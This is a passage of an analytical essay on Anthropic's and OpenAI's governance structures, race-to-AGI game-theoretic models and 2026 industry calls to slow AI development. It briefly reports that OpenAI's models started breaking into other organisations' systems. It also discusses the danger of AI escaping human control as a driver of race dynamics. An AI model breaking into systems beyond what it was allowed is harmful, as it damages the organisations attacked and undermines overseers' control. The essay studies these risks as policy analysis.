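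Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kingston also worries that the trust has lost experts on AI systems escaping human control, though he notes that Bernanke endorsed a book warning of that danger. The trustees may not need to be specialists, because their main task is to choose directors and judge whether those directors are honest with them. OpenAI's old board failed in 2023 because it lacked political skill, which Bernanke presumably has. But trustees who can't assess a technical claim themselves must rely on someone who can, and most people near Anthropic with that expertise work for the company.

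Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The company also argues that safety research depends on having the most capable models, which cost so much that only a commercially successful company can build them. In its listing documents, it warned investors that its decisions "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Few companies give investors such a warning. It will make it harder for shareholders to complain later if Anthropic puts safety first, but it doesn't require Anthropic to do so.

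### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Anthropic's board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the trust's four directors have enough votes to do it. If they refused, the trustees could replace them. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the whole board, which is formally a stronger right. But Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and most of its other directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's arrangement is better in this respect, because Amodei does not sit on the trust.

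Winning the vote might not settle the matter, however, because Amodei would keep his seat on the board. The founders' share controls that seat. If Mowshowitz is right about the filing, the founders could then ask employees to vote with them to overrule the trust. Anthropic's staff could help bring Amodei back this way without threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff had to do to bring Altman back. The trustees know this, so they would probably dismiss Amodei only if they expected most of the staff to accept it.

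Neither company caps the profits its shareholders can receive. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI Group is about one-fifth owned by a charity, which can't give its share back to the investors. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, ask the public to trust them to keep their pledge. Their position is more honest than OpenAI's in one respect, because they never raised donations or claimed a tax exemption for a charity and then moved its work into a company.

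Anthropic's structure protects the public least when it comes to who can sue. Shareholders with enough shares can sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance profit and purpose, as they can at any public benefit corporation. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers, who wrote that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The people the trust is meant to protect apparently can't enforce it. An attorney general can sue Anthropic for breaking consumer or other general laws, but at OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can also go to court to defend the charity's purpose.

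## Did founding rivals out of distrust make AI development safer?

The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, believed that joining the AI race would make it safer. Some evidence supports them, because safety practices have spread between companies. But even a well-governed developer adds competition, and the pressure to hurry has spread too. By September 2026, the leaders of both companies were saying that AI development had to slow down.

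Defenders of the new entrants argue that several developers can keep one another in check and prevent a monopoly over AGI. A careful developer can also show that safer methods work and that products built with them still sell, which puts pressure on the others to adopt them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top" and describes it as Anthropic's aim from the start.

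Critics answer that each new developer leaves less time to learn how to control the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about the United States and China, adds that racing takes money and people away from safety research and encourages secrecy. Each founding also gives the next founder an excuse. OpenAI justified itself by its distrust of Google, and anyone who distrusted OpenAI could then reason the same way.

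People disagree partly about whether racing changes how rivals behave. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a founder who assumes that a new company won't affect its competitors' speed will overestimate what the company can achieve.

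### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the critics' worry mathematically two years before OpenAI existed. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

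Enmity, *e*, measures how much worse each team considers a rival's success than its own. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows its own skill or any other team's. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or take full precautions if that value is above 1.

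When *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest skill to the highest. If *e* is also 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67%. The first two rows of the table use this formula, and the last two use the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived for teams that know more.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
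| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Nobody's skill | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 0.5 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everybody's skill | 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. They also found that extra teams, which usually add danger, can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

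Every team in the model has the same enmity, so none is especially trustworthy. Adding a trustworthy developer to the first example gives two hostile teams and a third that doesn't care who wins and therefore takes full precautions. The careful team is so slow that it wins only about 4% of the time. The other two respond by cutting their safety from 0.50 to 0.48, and the chance of disaster stays at almost exactly 50%. If the newcomer becomes as hostile to its rivals as they are to each other, the chance rises to 67%.

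The careful team would do more good if it were much more skilled than the others. This supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's insistence on working with the most capable models. It also shows the strategy's danger, because a developer without such an advantage can keep up only by being less careful.

### How well the model fits this history

Enmity is the part of the model that fits best. Someone who didn't mind who built AGI would have little reason to start a rival company, so founding one out of distrust adds a team that probably has high enmity. In 2017, three of OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, and that fear is close to the model's maximum enmity. Personal dislike is weaker evidence, because one can dislike a rival without thinking his success would be as bad as a catastrophe. For example, To Vima reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman and Amodei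 declined to join hands with the other leaders on stage and touched elbows.

The model's assumption of a single, decisive race fits real AI development worst. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model as a static game in which a disaster hits every firm equally. Developers have raced through many generations of AI models, and a company that loses one round can try again. A developer can also harm other people, lose customers and face lawsuits long before anyone builds AGI, so it has some reason to be careful now.

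The model also assumes that safety work only slows a developer down. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that progress in alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI itself. For example, training models on human feedback was key to making the early assistants. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published that method together in June 2017, while OpenAI's leaders were worrying about DeepMind's power. So some safety work helps a developer compete, and rivals can cooperate on it.

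There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that volunteers developed AI less safely when they fell behind. This agrees with the version of the model in which weak teams take the risks, and a new company usually starts behind. But the volunteers had far less to lose than a company's directors.

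Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, replaces the single gamble with a period of months in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. In this model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through the period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power to use for research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

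These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose the speed he had assumed. His comparisons are more useful. In his model, each company races harder when there are more of them, because with three companies each considers only a third of the danger its speed adds but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so slowing alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

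Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. OpenAI promised something like this in 2015, although its founders privately expected to become more secretive. Gan warns that real companies publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. His result is consistent with the earlier finding about knowledge, because a company that knows a rival is slightly ahead has a reason to hurry only if it lacks the rival's technology.

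### The promise to stop competing

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it.

Such a promise could greatly reduce the chance of disaster. Suppose three teams have skills of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, everybody knows this, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team, which is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If the second team stops, the lead becomes 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. The promise helps most when the top two teams are nearly level, but the second team then has the best hope of winning and least wants to stop.

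OpenAI has never publicly applied the promise. The wording leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is "value-aligned" and close enough to AGI, and it offers the two-year trigger only as what a typical condition "might be". Microsoft's veto over a merger with such a rival was another obstacle. OpenAI came closest in November 2023, when its board discussed a merger with Anthropic. But the directors had just dismissed Altman and needed someone to run the company, and they didn't say that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

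OpenAI kept citing its promise to step aside as a safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the promise alongside the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) published a new statement of how OpenAI would work, *Our principles*. Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the statement no longer mentioned stepping aside.

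Altman wrote instead that he expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Under these new principles, OpenAI would resume its own work after collaborating, whereas in the Charter it had promised to help somebody else finish. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company seems to have let the promise lapse without withdrawing it.

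By September 2026, the promise in OpenAI's Charter was close to a real test. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Anthropic's chief executive had himself pressed for the promise. OpenAI has not said whether it thinks Anthropic meets the Charter's conditions. It can avoid the question as long as it expects to be first, and in August Altman was predicting that OpenAI would have AGI by the end of the year.

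### Speed and standards after each founding

The strongest evidence that OpenAI hastened the race is how its rivals responded to ChatGPT, released in November 2022. OpenAI's founders had set out to restrain Google, but according to Karen Hao, Google's leaders reacted to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" and merging the company's two AI laboratories to build a competitor. Zuckerberg regretted having stayed out and committed Meta's full resources, and Chinese investors began to fund very large models. Google might have built such models anyway, since its researchers had invented the design behind them, but its leaders had resisted training on that scale before ChatGPT.

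Anthropic did try to avoid this. It had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. By doing so, it probably gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. The decision delayed the race by only a few months, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing, at least once, to give up money for safety. The short delay is also consistent with Gan's result that restraint by one company achieves little.

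Anthropic has had more success in spreading written rules. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order suggests a race to the top, though Anthropic wasn't the only influence, because the British government had also asked developers for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

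Safety policies are easier to copy than to follow. In April 2026 OpenAI updated its framework for tracking when models become dangerous, and eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* called it "detailed, serious work". Five months later, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns that people inside the company raised well before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Anthropic has also loosened some of its own rules.

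The dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 supports both sides. In February Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. OpenAI signed its own agreement on 28 February, and in March the government ordered its agents to stop using Claude, as Desmarais describes. A competitor was ready to take the work that Anthropic had refused on principle. But some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude, evidently rewarding Anthropic for a refusal that had lost the company its largest possible public client. By April investors valued Anthropic as highly as OpenAI.

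### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Two more OpenAI founders later started their own companies. Musk's departure had worried his former colleagues. Altman testified that in 2018 they wondered what would happen with "Mr. Musk's competitive effort", as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter asking every developer to pause the training of more powerful models for six months. In April he said he wanted to create a third option besides Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. He was making the counterweight argument again, and OpenAI was now one of the companies he thought needed a counterweight.

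Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with two co-founders. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, so that customers and deadlines could not hurry them. Their announcement criticised nobody, but in his 2023 memo Sutskever had accused Altman of lying. The plan removes the commercial pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted, but it doesn't end the race, because the founders also intended to improve their AI's capabilities as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead.

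Musk and Sutskever therefore followed the same path as the Amodeis. They all helped build a developer that was supposed to be more trustworthy than Google, lost confidence in it or its leaders, and started another. Their motives were mixed, and Musk's demand for control in 2017 makes him the weakest example of a founder moved by safety. But the race model depends on the number of teams and how they regard one another, not on why their founders started them.

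### What founders and critics say about cooperation

On 12 September 2026 the men at the centre of these quarrels agreed. Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed, and Hassabis had called the direction correct. Altman also told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

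Amodei still defends Anthropic's attempt to start a race to the top, but he wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, because AI had been advancing "drastically" fast since about the summer. Six days earlier, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. People who run two of the leading developers would rather not admit this, so their statements are strong evidence that competing developers are advancing AI faster than safety work can keep up, though weaker evidence of what the companies will do.

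One proposal shows how a race to the top can work. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Within days, Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But opening an office to evaluators costs a developer much less than delaying a profitable model.

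Musk suggested that competitors should test each other's models for a week or two before release, because they "have an incentive to keep the others honest". This would make the founders' distrust useful, but each company would also have a reason to exaggerate its rivals' faults. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body. Zuckerberg thinks each company should ensure safety by itself, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "we don't need any new laws" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

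Karpf agrees with Amodei about the commercial race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their appeals were just a bid for rules that would favour them. Gan's model explains why a company might sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to go first. If the companies refuse Sacks's challenge, that would therefore suggest that change requires a law, not necessarily that their appeals are insincere.

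Amodei also applies the counterweight argument to countries. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wants agreements with authoritarian governments too, starting with a ban on uses such as biological weapons. An agreement on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself would be the hardest to reach.

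So far the companies have agreed to much less than that. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and audits. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei called it "a start". The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by hurrying. In his model, even requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

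In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) returned to whether he should have worked on AI at all. He answered that when a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. That is a good reason for a careful person to join a field that already has many developers, but a weaker defence of founding another company, which adds to their number.

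### A world without OpenAI

Nobody can say how long Google would have waited if OpenAI had never existed. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. This suggests that somebody would have kept trying to build AGI, but it doesn't show that any of these projects would have found the money for a model like GPT-3 or released a chatbot to the public.

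It is also impossible to know what people would have done with the extra years. In Gan's model, delay lowers the danger only if safety researchers learn enough in the meantime. Many of them needed large models to experiment on, and OpenAI and Anthropic paid for both the models and the researchers. Google might have employed the same people, or it might have let them do less. Without a competitor, it could also have waited more freely for their results, but it would have had less reason to share them.

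The founders mainly feared what would happen once someone had AGI. Even if the world gets through that safely, the outcome alone won't show that founding rivals helped, and a bad outcome won't show that it hurt, because Google might have had the same result without them.
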